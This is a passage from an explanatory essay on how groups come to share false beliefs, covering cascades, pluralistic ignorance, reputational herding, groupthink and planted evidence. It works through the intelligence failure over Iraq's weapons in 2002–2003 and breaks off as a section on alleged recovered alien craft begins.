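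Compartments limit the damage when somebody leaks information, and they can also produce better judgements. Banerjee's result about hiding the first few choices suggests that analysts in separate compartments might be less likely to make the same mistakes than analysts who work together. But someone has to collect the analysts' conclusions and reasons before they hear each other's.

One trusted person with access to all 100 compartments could do this for a question like the one about the rumoured programme. She would need only a yes or no from each. Admitting her to a compartment of 20 people would raise its yearly risk of a leak from 9.5% to 10%. The greater danger is that she would know about every compartment in the ministry, so a foreign service that recruited her could learn about all of them from one person.

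## Other ways a group can come to share a false belief

A group can also agree on something false for reasons largely unrelated to learning from one another's decisions. Members may say things they do not believe, avoid unwelcome news, or all have seen the same forged document. The group looks unanimous to an outsider in each case, but a remedy that works in one can make another worse.

### Pluralistic ignorance

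Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a view but each thinks the others accept it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the term to a 1931 book by the psychologists Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz. Katz had found that most white members of student fraternities claimed no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but thought they were in the minority and consistently voted against admission.

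The best-known study of pluralistic ignorance is Prentice and Miller's, from 1993. Princeton students reported being less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student and their own friends were. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the view they wrongly attributed to everyone else, while the women's did not.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked new Princeton students the same kind of question. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. The gap is fairly small, and both figures are above the middle of the scale. These students exaggerated other people's enthusiasm more than they hid their own disapproval.

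Some of the students then discussed this gap in groups, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, those who had discussed the gap reported about three drinks a week and the others about five. The researchers followed up only 143 of the 452 students and relied on self-reported drinking, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Discussing the gap changed estimates of the average student's comfort with drinking no more than the other discussion did, so it seems to have worked by weakening the pressure to conform.

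A secret ballot can distinguish pluralistic ignorance from a cascade. Lena, the third official in the radar example, sincerely thinks the radar probably works, so she would vote the same way in secret. But a group in pluralistic ignorance would vote against its own public position.

The three officials who believe in the secret project are harder to classify. Their belief is sincere, but each is mistaken about what the other two have seen. Miller describes a similar mistake in classrooms, where students who are lost do not ask questions for fear of looking stupid, but each assumes that the others are silent because they understand the lecture.

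Miller also explains that large groups misjudge themselves because people can't observe everybody and so generalise from the members they notice, who often hold the strongest views. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates each thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was, partly because hardliners had made themselves its spokesmen. In the ministry, the people who hint most about a secret project are probably those most convinced of it.

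### Saying what one does not believe

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of real or imagined social pressure. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, it does not require anyone to be mistaken about other people. The citizens of a dictatorship, for example, may all recite a slogan while knowing that none of them believes it.

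People who pretend to hold an opinion usually have to misrepresent what they know as well, in order to be convincing. An official who pretends to favour the radar can't keep mentioning its failed tests. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification, and it does more lasting damage because it hides evidence from others. Officials who join the ministry later never hear about the failed tests, so they come to believe sincerely what their seniors only pretended to believe.

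This kind of agreement can end suddenly. Suppose ten officials all privately think the radar is useless. One will say so unprompted, another once one colleague has, another once two colleagues have, and so on up to nine. One objection then sets off all the rest. But if the second official needed two colleagues to speak first instead of one, the first objector would remain alone, and the office would look almost as united as before. An outsider could not tell these two offices apart in advance.

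Private behaviour can reveal falsifiers. An official who praises the radar in meetings but avoids depending on it probably does not believe in it, while an official in a cascade would use it.

### Enforcing a norm that almost nobody holds

People sometimes go further and punish others for breaking a rule that they themselves dislike. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, explain this as a way of seeming sincere. Someone who merely complies might be an opportunist, so people who fear that others can see through them can easily protect themselves by attacking a rule-breaker.

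They tested the idea with a simulation of 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm. Everyone else opposes it, with a strength between 0 and 0.38. An opponent complies when the share of neighbours demanding compliance, minus the share demanding the opposite, exceeds the strength of their opposition. Demanding compliance from others takes extra effort, so an opponent starts doing so only when this difference exceeds that strength by more than 0.125, which is equivalent to one extra neighbour.

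Suppose three believers live side by side, and an opponent borders all three. The pressure on that opponent is three eighths, which is enough to make nearly any opponent comply and about two thirds of them demand compliance from others. Those who do so add to the pressure on their own neighbours, who give in as well, and the norm spreads across the grid. Eventually the believers can stop enforcing it, because their opponents enforce it on one another.

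In the simulation, five believers could start this process among 995 opponents if they were next to each other, but not if they were scattered at random. When every agent could see every other, believers had little effect until they made up about a third of the population. Adding links between distant parts of the grid also made the norm less likely to spread. Compartments divide an organisation into small neighbourhoods with few links between them, so if the simulation is a good guide, a few believers would have more influence in a compartmented ministry than in an open one.

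In a simulation by Centola and colleagues, the norm collapsed when opponents who had only pretended to support it could become sincere believers, but lasted longer when they kept pretending. It collapsed because sincere believers stopped putting pressure on others once everyone nearby complied, and the remaining opponents could then do as they liked.

A simulation can show that such a process is possible but not that it is common. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that apparent cases are easy to find, but that it may be nearly impossible to prove the norm's supporters are pretending. The clearest sign of which process is at work is how the group responds to someone who objects. Members of a cascade lose nothing when a colleague disagrees, and may learn something. In simple pluralistic ignorance, people fear a punishment that few would carry out, so one objector can be enough to end the pretence.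 Where people do enforce the norm, they attack the objector, though the loudest attackers may privately agree.

### Protecting a reputation

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) describe managers who copy other managers' investments and disregard substantial evidence of their own because they worry about how the labour market will judge them. Economists call this reputational herding. In the model, two managers of unknown ability invest in turn, and the market judges them by their choices and profits. Able managers tend to receive the same evidence, so a failure that both managers share may look like bad luck, while a manager who fails alone looks incompetent.

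The temptation can be greater when nobody will ever learn who was right, as often happens with secret work. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have an even chance of being competent. A competent official always reads a test correctly, and an incompetent one guesses at random. Their superior does not know whether the radar works, so she can judge them only by whether they agree. If both report honestly, they always agree when both are competent and agree half the time otherwise. Agreement raises her estimate of the chance that Omar is competent from 50% to 60%, and disagreement lowers it to 33%.

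Omar does better by repeating Ruth's verdict, even if a document in his safe makes him 90% sure she is wrong. If the superior expects him to copy Ruth, agreeing with Ruth no longer impresses the superior, but disagreeing will still make the superior think less of him.

The calculation changes if everyone will eventually find out whether the radar works. The superior would then put Omar's chance of being competent at 67% if he turned out to be right and at zero if he turned out to be wrong. Omar is 90% sure that Ruth is wrong, so he could expect an average rating of 60% if he contradicted her and 7% if he agreed with her.

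An organisation can therefore look for reputational herding by asking for advice anonymously. Lena would give the same advice, because she is copying other officials to get the right answer. Omar would change his advice, and he could cite the document in his safe.

### Preferring not to know

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term groupthink in 1972, after studying American policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He proposed that close-knit groups of competent people can make disastrous decisions because they value agreement too highly. He listed eight symptoms, including a sense of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and "mindguards", members who appoint themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information.

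Groupthink has been far more popular than the evidence justifies. Janis knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for symptoms of groupthink, and later researchers disputed his account of the episodes. Laboratory tests have given mixed results. Several of the symptoms would also appear in a group whose members were simply afraid of their boss. Forty years after Janis's book, Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, knew of no formal study of wishful thinking across a whole firm or market, though he found many suggestive case studies and official inquiries.

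Bénabou built a model of groupthink in which nobody wants to conform and nobody has private evidence, so a cascade cannot occur. Members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same bad news about it. Each can face the news and stop wasting effort, or put it out of mind and enjoy hope until the results arrive. If colleagues who ignore the news make the losses worse by carrying on, the truth becomes more painful and a member has more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If colleagues' optimism helps the project, as it might in a sports team, the bad news matters less and members find it easier to face.

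Let q be the chance of good news, H and L the value of the project after good and bad news, and d the share of a member's results that depends on what the others do. For some groups in which members care moderately about feeling hopeful, universal realism and universal denial can each sustain themselves if

(1 − q)(H − L) < d × (−L)

If q is 70%, H is 1 and L is −1, the left side is 0.6. The condition then holds if 80% of a member's results depend on the others, but not if 50% do. With strong enough dependence, the same people could either face or deny the same news. Junior staff tend to follow their managers' attitude, because the managers' mistakes affect them most.

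Bénabou cites laboratory evidence that individuals avoid bad news. In two experiments, people learned how they ranked on intelligence and, in one, also on looks. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so implied nothing about the participants.

He also looks at what people do with their own money, which helps separate wishful thinking from pretence. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never moved the money. Some may not have got round to it, but people who privately expected a collapse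 would have had a strong reason to sell.

Both groupthink and a cascade involve sincere belief, so a secret ballot or a look at members' savings would not tell them apart, but offering members more evidence might. Lena would gladly read another test report, while a member of a group in denial would find a reason not to. A single piece of bad news may not help such a group. In Bénabou's model, sufficiently bad news can force members to face the facts, but it can push a realistic group into denial if members' fates are closely tied. The theory does not fit the three officials in the ministry, because they have nothing at stake in whether the secret project exists.

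### Planted evidence

In all these cases the members deceive themselves or one another, but someone may instead deceive them deliberately by giving many of them the same false signal. They might receive copies of a forged report, watch a rigged demonstration, or hear the same story from a superior they trust. Each person then reasons correctly from what looks like evidence.

The contract that the budget officer found had a likelihood ratio of 40. Suppose she now thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody wants to mislead her and would certainly have planted such a contract if there were no project. The chance of her finding one if there is no project then rises from 1% to about 11%, so the likelihood ratio falls to 3.7 and her belief that the project exists drops from 82% to 29%.

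Finding more contracts would not help much. If the deceiver could have forged all of them, there would be at least a 10% chance of finding them even if there were no project. Together they would have a likelihood ratio of at most 10, so her belief could not exceed 53%. To be more confident than that, she would need evidence that the deceiver could not have produced.

Comparing notes would correct the three officials' mistake, but it can make planted evidence more convincing, because everyone's story matches. The stories may match too well, though, since real evidence usually contains some contradictions. If ten officials each had an independent test that was right 70% of the time, the chance that all ten results would be good is under 3%, even if the radar works.

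A deceiver can start a cascade by misleading only its first few members. Forged test results for Ruth and Omar would be enough to make every later official back the radar. An investigator could find the deception only in the evidence those two received, because the later officials would have no forged documents.

### Telling the explanations apart

The answers below are typical of each explanation, and a real group may fit more than one row.

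| Explanation | Do members believe it privately? | Is confidence high? | Would one public fact end it? | Do others punish dissenters? | Did anyone see evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Yes | No | Yes, even a weak one | No | Yes, the first few |
| One report counted many times | Yes | Yes | Only if it exposes the shared source | No | Perhaps one person |
| Pluralistic ignorance | No | Only in public | Yes, such as a poll result | Rarely, but members expect it | Perhaps, but they keep quiet |
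| Enforced norm | No | Only in public | Rarely | Yes | Perhaps, but they keep quiet |
| Reputational herding | Not always | It varies | Yes, if it shows who was right | Dissenters' careers suffer | Yes, and some ignore it |
| Groupthink | Yes | Yes | Not reliably | Often | Yes, and they look away |
| Planted evidence | Yes | Yes | Only if it exposes the deception | No | Yes, but it is false |

Two hypothetical navies, one northern and one southern, have each fitted fifty ships with a submarine detector that does not work. In each navy, every captain praises the device in the yearly report, nobody has asked for a trial, and the one captain who criticised it has retired. Each admiralty holds a ballot that it describes as secret, and all one hundred captains answer that the device works.

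Captains who are afraid to speak may also doubt that the ballot is secret, so the ships' logs are a better guide to what they believe. In dangerous waters, northern captains rely on the device, while southern captains switch it off and post extra lookouts. The northern captains also stayed on good terms with their critic, whom they thought mistaken. The southern captains stopped speaking to theirs, and several of those who denounced him most loudly never used the device themselves. The southern captains' use of the device and treatment of their critic show that their navy has an enforced norm.

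The northern captains are sincere, but at 99% sure they are too confident for a simple cascade. When the investigator asks for their reasons, they cite other captains, and all the reports trace back to one demonstration that the manufacturer gave in a harbour, so they have counted one report many times. If the manufacturer rigged the demonstration, this is also a case of planted evidence, which only an examination of the equipment could establish.

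Suppose the demonstration justified only 75% confidence. The admiralty holds a public trial and the device fails, which is twenty times as likely if the device does not work as if it does. A northern captain who was 99% sure that it works is still 83% sure after the trial. A captain who learned before the trial that all the praise came from one demonstration would have dropped to 75%, and the failure takes him to 13%.

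The trial would tell southern captains little about the device, since they already know it does not work. It would mainly give them a safe reason to say so. A ballot they trusted to be secret would also help, because publishing its result would show each captain that the others had been pretending too. In the northern navy, publishing the result of an equally trustworthy ballot would make matters worse, because every captain would learn that the other forty-nine sincerely believe in the device.

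## Iraq's missing weapons, 2002–2003

In March 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq. Its leaders said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. He had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. American and British intelligence agencies had been wrong, and so had many of Saddam's own generals, who thought that some other part of the regime must have the weapons.

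Investigators could study this false belief from both the Iraqi side and the American and British side. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned captured officials. In 2004 it published its conclusions in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (the DCI was the head of the CIA). Coalition forces also seized millions of pages of Iraqi records and many recordings of Saddam's meetings. Official inquiries in Washington and London examined what American and British agencies had known.

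### Weapons that had once existed

The belief began with good evidence. Iraqi forces used more than 100,000 chemical munitions against Iranian troops and Iraq's own people in the 1980s and in 1991. By 1991 Iraq had nerve agent warheads for its missiles and hundreds of tons of chemical agent.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations ordered it to disarm and kept economic sanctions in place. Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. In July, Saddam Hussein had large numbers of the hidden weapons secretly destroyed, without keeping the records that could later have proved it. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the undeclared chemical stockpile was destroyed then and that production never resumed, although Saddam hoped to restart it once sanctions ended.

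In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed far more than before, including boxes of documents that officials had planted on Kamil's chicken farm. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that uses the captured recordings, this was a real attempt to tell the truth while saving face. The inspectors took it as proof that Iraq had deceived them for years. They withdrew in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. People who had suspected Iraq of hiding weapons in 1991 had been right, and they had since seen little that could show the weapons were gone.

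### What the generals had seen

Before the war, American intelligence received reports that Iraq would use chemical weapons if coalition troops crossed a "red line" around Baghdad. In *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad*, the Iraq Survey Group explains that the red line was real, but that it was the innermost of several rings of conventional defences. Iraqi officers had first learned this arrangement at the British military academy at Sandhurst in the 1950s. Many generals nevertheless believed there was a secret plan to use chemical weapons, though none of them knew any details and the investigators found no evidence that it existed.

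| Official | What he had seen | What he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Sultan Hashim Ahmad, defence minister | No mention of such weapons in planning meetings | Others might have discussed them at a higher level |
| Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, minister for arms production | No weapons programme in his ministry or outside it | Saddam might have hidden something |
| A senior officer in the Special Security Organization | A plan for seven rings of defence | Saddam's son Qusay controlled the weapons |
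| Kamal Mustafa, a Republican Guard commander | No such weapons in his command | The red line was a simple conventional plan |
| Amar al-Samarrai, head of the chemical corps | Preparations for defence against chemical attack | There was no plan, or he would have known |
| Ali Hasan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" | No chemical weapons in any war plan after 1991 | Iraq had none left, though many colleagues disagreed |

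The three men at the bottom of the table would probably have known most about any plan. They were also the surest that there was none, although they had strong legal reasons to tell their captors so. The defence minister, reasoning like the officials with a hundred empty compartments, thought that chemical weapons would have been discussed in a different, compartmented meeting.

For Iraqi officers, seeing no chemical weapons was especially weak evidence that none existed. In the 1980s the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected Saddam, had brought unmarked chemical shells to Republican Guard units and told them where to fire. The investigators think commanders got no advance notice. A general who remembered this would have expected to see no shells even if they existed. One former officer did point out that in 2003 there were no decontamination units, no handlers waiting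 for convoys and no warnings to put on protective clothing. But an officer could notice this only in his own sector, and only once fighting was close.

The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study based on captured documents and interviews, found that several senior Iraqi officials still thought it possible, months after the war, that Iraq had hidden weapons. They insisted they had no direct knowledge of any. Some pointed out that Iraq had used such weapons before and might need them against Iran, and found it plausible that another unit had them. At least one also cited Western governments' confidence that the weapons existed.

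Huwaysh seems to have reasoned in the same way. He told the Iraq Survey Group that in the autumn of 2002 Saddam asked his ministers what inspectors could possibly find, "when we have nothing". Huwaysh knew a great deal about Iraq's arms industry, but he could not see why President Bush would make such stark threats without irrefutable information. If he had put the chance of hidden weapons at 20%, and thought such threats four times as likely if the weapons existed, he should have raised his estimate to 50%. He wrongly assumed that Washington had better evidence than he did.

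Some of Washington's evidence came from Iraqis. Before the war, a senior foreign ministry official reported that Saddam had decided to use chemical weapons, and a Kurdish party member reported that four commanders had authority to fire them. Mustafa, named as one of the four, denied this after he surrendered. If such informants were repeating what Iraqi officers commonly assumed, Iraqi rumour helped create the American confidence that made Iraqi officials take the rumour seriously. Circular reporting is plausible here, but nobody has shown how the informants knew what they reported.

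### Fear and mixed messages

Saddam feared a coup more than an invasion, and he organised the army accordingly. Kevin Woods, a leader of the Iraqi Perspectives Project, said that the regime discouraged senior officers from talking to one another, even about military matters, and had informers in every unit (Washington Institute, *Captured Documents*, 2010). A general who asked colleagues whether they had chemical shells might have looked like a spy or a plotter.

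The same fear affected Saddam's closest advisers. *The Quartet*, the part of the Iraq Survey Group's report on his four most senior lieutenants, describes men who distrusted one another and were physically afraid of him. The regime had jailed one man's son-in-law for two years. Saddam's questions could also alarm people. In 2001 he asked Huwaysh whether he was running any programmes without Saddam's knowledge. Huwaysh took this for a test of loyalty and said no. Afterwards he wondered why Saddam had asked, and speculated that Qusay might be running something in secret.

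Saddam made matters worse by giving people different impressions at different times:

| When | What Saddam told people | How they took it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw" | A closed meeting of the leadership heard this |
| Before December 2002 | Generals should do their jobs and leave the rest to him | Many thought he had weapons in reserve |
| December 2002 | Iraq had no such weapons | Generals were shocked, and morale fell |
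| March 2003 | "Resist one week and after that I will take over" | Ministers thought he had a secret weapon |

In December 2002, Saddam Hussein told his top commanders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and asked other officials to confirm it. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the commanders believed him. He was sincere and was the one man who knew the answer, so his statement considerably weakened the belief that Iraq had such weapons. But inspectors had just returned, so he had a reason to deny having weapons whether or not he had them. His remark in March 2003 then revived the idea that he was holding something back, though the investigators think he probably meant an insurgency.

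Whether Saddam was bluffing is still disputed. According to the Iraqi Perspectives Project, he saw advantages in letting his enemies suspect he had weapons while trying to convince the West that he did not. Majid recalled that Saddam rejected a colleague's suggestion to remove all doubt because doing so might encourage Israel to attack.

Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, rejects the idea that Iraq deliberately bluffed about having weapons. Iraq had been telling the world for a decade that it had none, and scholars have found no such strategy in the captured records. An Iraqi general who had named the supposed strategy "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew the claim and admitted that Western media reports had influenced him. *Sanctions with Inspectors* likewise found no new evidence of a bluff. On that account, Iraqi leaders concealed past programmes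 because they feared that every admission would bring more punishment, and their experience after 1995 seemed to confirm this fear. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates.

The recordings deserve more weight than the interviews, because detainees often played down their own part and blamed people who were dead or abroad, as the Iraq Survey Group warned. A general who said that Saddam had misled him was also excusing his own mistake. The accounts of hints in 2002 and 2003 come mostly from such interviews. They may well be accurate, since several officials described similar remarks, but those officials had also had years to hear one another's explanations.

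### What Saddam thought the CIA knew

The journalist Steve Coll used some 2,000 hours of recordings of Saddam's meetings for his book *The Achilles Trap*. According to Geary's (2024) review in a CIA journal, one of the book's main findings is that Saddam believed the American government knew he had destroyed his weapons and wanted to remove him anyway. Coll writes, in a sentence quoted by Open Magazine, that a CIA capable of so huge a mistake "was not part of Saddam's worldview". The Foreign Service Journal (2010) published a similar account, in which Baghdad assumed that Washington knew the truth when making its decisions about inspectors in 1998.

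This would explain why Saddam saw little point in proving his innocence. In 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek his overthrow, and the secretary of state had already rejected the argument that disarmament should end sanctions. In early 2003 his party warned officials that the Americans planned to smuggle in trucks and containers with false evidence, a plan that would make sense if they knew there were no weapons to find.

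If Saddam thought that Israel might attack once it learned the truth, he must have thought that Israel did not already know it, although he might have expected the CIA to tell its ally. Majid's story about Israel and Coll's reading of the tapes can therefore both be true only if Saddam believed that the CIA knew and Israel did not, or if he changed his mind. Geary also cautions that Coll relied heavily on oral histories, which can be distorted by bad memory and score-settling, though Coll rarely rested a claim on only one or two of them.

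Huwaysh did not know whether Iraq had weapons, and he inferred from Washington's threats that the Americans had proof. Saddam knew Iraq had none, so he inferred from the same threats that the Americans were lying. Neither man seems to have considered that the Americans might be sincerely mistaken.

### Estimates built on estimates

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint formal judgement, concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A former Clinton administration official recalls in a Brookings article (2016) that analysts had been telling him much the same for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) argued that official assessments had become much more alarming in 2002, apparently without new evidence. It quoted the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who told Congress after the invasion that the government had seen the existing evidence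 "in a dramatic new light" because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both accounts could be right if the agencies had long suspected that Iraq had these weapons but became certain only in 2002.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004 attributed the error partly to "layering", in which analysts based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the doubts. In 2005 the Silberman–Robb Commission, which President Bush had appointed, traced an example in the chemical estimate. Satellite images of ammunition depots showed tanker trucks of a kind that Iraq had once used when moving chemical munitions. Analysts inferred that Iraq was moving such munitions again, that it therefore had stocks, and that it had probably restarted production. The estimate put the stock at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it made in the past year.

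If each of four such steps had an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be 41%. An analyst who treated the first three as settled would report 80%. The first step was also doubtful, because trucks of that kind had ordinary uses, such as carrying water. The commission found that some of the apparent increase in activity came from satellites photographing the sites more often. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group investigated the Musayyib depot, which had seemed to have the strongest link to chemical weapons, and found that no chemical activity had taken place there.

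Analysts also knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and that they had badly underestimated its weapons programmes before 1991. Geary writes that they were determined not to make that mistake again. Because they assumed Iraq was good at hiding things, it was hard for any evidence to count in its favour.

In 2002 American intelligence overheard two Republican Guard commanders discussing an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Secretary of State Colin Powell played the recording to the United Nations in February 2003 as confirmation that Iraq had such weapons. According to the Iraqi Perspectives Project, the regime was trying to clear away traces of old programmes so that inspectors would have nothing to misinterpret. A regime might have given that order either to hide nerve agents or to prove that it had none, so the recording was little help in telling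 which Iraq was doing.

The commission also criticised the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence summary the president receives each morning. Its dramatic headlines and constant repetition made it seem that many reports corroborated each other when there were very few sources. The budget officer who heard one story about a hangar by four routes faced the same problem.

### Curveball

The belief that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build laboratories on trailers and had seen an accident that killed several workers. The Germans passed summaries to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost a hundred reports from him in 2000 and 2001.

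The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying he disliked Americans and spoke no English. Only one American official met him before the war, to take medical samples, and found him badly hungover and speaking excellent English. When the official raised concerns shortly before Powell's speech, a CIA colleague replied by email that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had or had not said.

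Satellite images also cast doubt on Curveball's account. They showed a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out, but analysts suggested that the Iraqis had built it to deceive satellites. The Silberman–Robb Commission heard that a German official had warned the CIA in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be inventing his story, although senior CIA officials disputed how far the warning had been passed on.

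Powell told the United Nations that four sources had reported the mobile laboratories. One was Curveball. Another had come through an Iraqi exile group, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody attached the warning to his original report, so analysts went on using it. A third withdrew his account after the war. If four independent sources each had a likelihood ratio of 4, together they would move even odds to 256 to 1. Curveball alone would move them to 4 to 1, and without him they would stay even.

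German intelligence passed the reports of Curveball, its Iraqi source on mobile laboratories, to both the British and the Americans. An official who treated the British and American assessments as independent would therefore have counted the same source twice. The Butler Review, the British inquiry of 2004, concluded that the reports on mobile laboratories were seriously flawed.

The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. By then the Iraq Survey Group had learned that he had lost his job in 1995, when he was supposedly starting work on the trailers. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam.

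The Germans had good reason to protect an informant, but the secrecy prevented the people who relied on him from checking his employment history and questioning him about it, which could have exposed him. The hundred reports looked like a large body of evidence, but they all depended on his honesty.

### A report that the experts could not read

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. While officials were drafting it, chemical weapons specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff objected that the evidence did not justify stating as fact that Iraq was producing chemical agents. Brian Jones, who led their branch, later said that senior officials told the specialists that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had a new report that removed their doubts but was too sensitive for them to see.

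The report came from a new source whom MI6 had not yet fully tested. The specialists in chemical weapons could not read it, and the senior officials who had read it lacked their expertise. The dossier kept the stronger wording. The Butler Review concluded that the experts should have seen the report, and revealed that MI6 had withdrawn it in July 2003 because the source was unreliable.

The Chilcot Inquiry reported in 2016 that somebody had pointed out in the autumn of 2002 that the source's description of chemical agents in glass containers resembled a scene in a popular film. A chemical weapons specialist would probably have noticed at once that glass containers were unusual. But the specialists had to rely on their superiors' confidence, which was weak evidence because their superiors were relying on MI6, and MI6 was relying on an untested source.

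### Uranium from Niger

From October 2001 the Italian intelligence service sent the CIA reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger, in West Africa. In February 2002 the CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask about it. Wilson thought such a sale was very unlikely. He also reported that a former prime minister had told him Iraq made an approach about trade in 1999, which the former prime minister took to mean uranium. The Senate committee found that most analysts read Wilson's information as support for the original reports, while the State Department's analysts thought it confirmed their doubts.

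The Italian reports were based on a set of documents. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office about a decade before the letter was dated.

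By then the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger seemed to have support from several governments. French intelligence had told the Americans that it believed the claim, but the Senate committee found that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents. In October 2002 the CIA had persuaded the White House to take the claim out of a presidential speech. President Bush made it anyway in his January 2003 State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government.

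The British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa is harder to judge. The Butler Review concluded that it was well-founded, because it relied on several reports about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999 and the British did not have the forged documents when they made their assessment. If so, the claim was not an example of circular reporting. But some of the intelligence belonged to another country's service and the British could not share it, so the Americans could not check whether it was independent. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and Iraqi officials said that the 1999 visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. This evidence weakens the British conclusion but does not prove that its sources were wrong.

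### Which explanation fits

People on both sides mostly believed what they said, as their behaviour suggests. American troops, for example, entered Iraq in heavy chemical protection suits. One writer, in an article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), would have found lying a less worrying explanation for the error than a failure of the whole system. According to Geary, Coll similarly concluded that the Bush administration did not intentionally mislead the public about the weapons, but exaggerated the evidence and engaged in "unabashed fearmongering". Officials could have believed in the weapons and still wanted the war for other reasons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes one school of historians who think the main motive was the threat from Iraq's weapons, and another who think it was the desire to preserve American dominance.

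The Iraqi generals' belief in the weapons was close to a false common belief. They had no recent evidence, and each could suppose that someone else had the weapons. They drew the same outdated conclusion from shared, accurate memories of the 1980s, rather than copying one another's decisions in sequence like the officials in a simple cascade. The belief was fairly fragile, since Saddam's announcement in December shook it badly. Republican Guard units in one corps left their chemical equipment in barracks when the war began, so their commander, at least, was not planning for a chemical battle.

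Double counting explains more of the American and British error than analysts suppressing their own evidence to follow the majority. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and called the uranium claim highly dubious in the October estimate. Energy Department experts disputed the view that some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, and after the war investigators found that Iraq had used such tubes for rockets. These disagreements were on record, but they had little influence compared with the evidence about mobile laboratories and trucks and the repeated reports, which seemed to support one another.

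The evidence on career pressure is mixed. The Senate committee and the Silberman–Robb Commission found no sign that politicians had forced analysts to change their judgements, though several Democratic senators thought the committee had taken too narrow a view of pressure. The commission acknowledged that the atmosphere did not encourage scepticism. One analyst who questioned Curveball's story after the war told the commission that a superior had accused him of making waves. Pressure can also affect analysts without any order being given. Agencies have to stay close to the officials they serve or risk irrelevance, as FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark?* (2011) points out, and analysts in 2002 knew which conclusion those officials expected.

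Some of the worst evidence came from deliberate deception, since Curveball lied and somebody forged the Niger documents. Neither deception could have created the belief alone. Analysts accepted such reports quickly because they already thought Iraq had banned weapons, and the reports then made them more certain.

The inspections were the best chance to correct the mistake. Between November 2002 and March 2003, inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. Suppose an official had been 90% sure that Iraq had weapons. If the inspections had a 90% chance of finding real stockpiles, finding none should have lowered the official's belief to 47%. If Iraq was so good at hiding weapons that the inspections had only a 10% chance, the belief should have fallen only to 89%. The failure to find stockpiles therefore gave officials who assumed Iraq was still as skilled at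 deception as it had been in the early 1990s little reason to change their minds.

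## The belief in recovered alien craft inside the US defence establishment

A number of current and former military and intelligence officials believe that the United States has recovered crashed alien spacecraft and that a hidden programme is trying to copy the technology. One of them, the former intelligence officer David Grusch, testified to this under oath before a House subcommittee in July 2023. According to Perez (2023), in *UFO whistleblower claims he’s under threat for revealing secret ops*, Grusch learned of the programme while working at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. He had not seen any craft himself, and his testimony rested on what more than 40 people had told him over four years.

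In 2022 the Pentagon set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) to look into UFO reports, and that December Congress told it to write a history of the government's dealings with UFOs since 1945. AARO's first volume, *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (March 2024), found no evidence that anyone in government or industry had ever possessed alien technology.

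### What the witnesses told AARO

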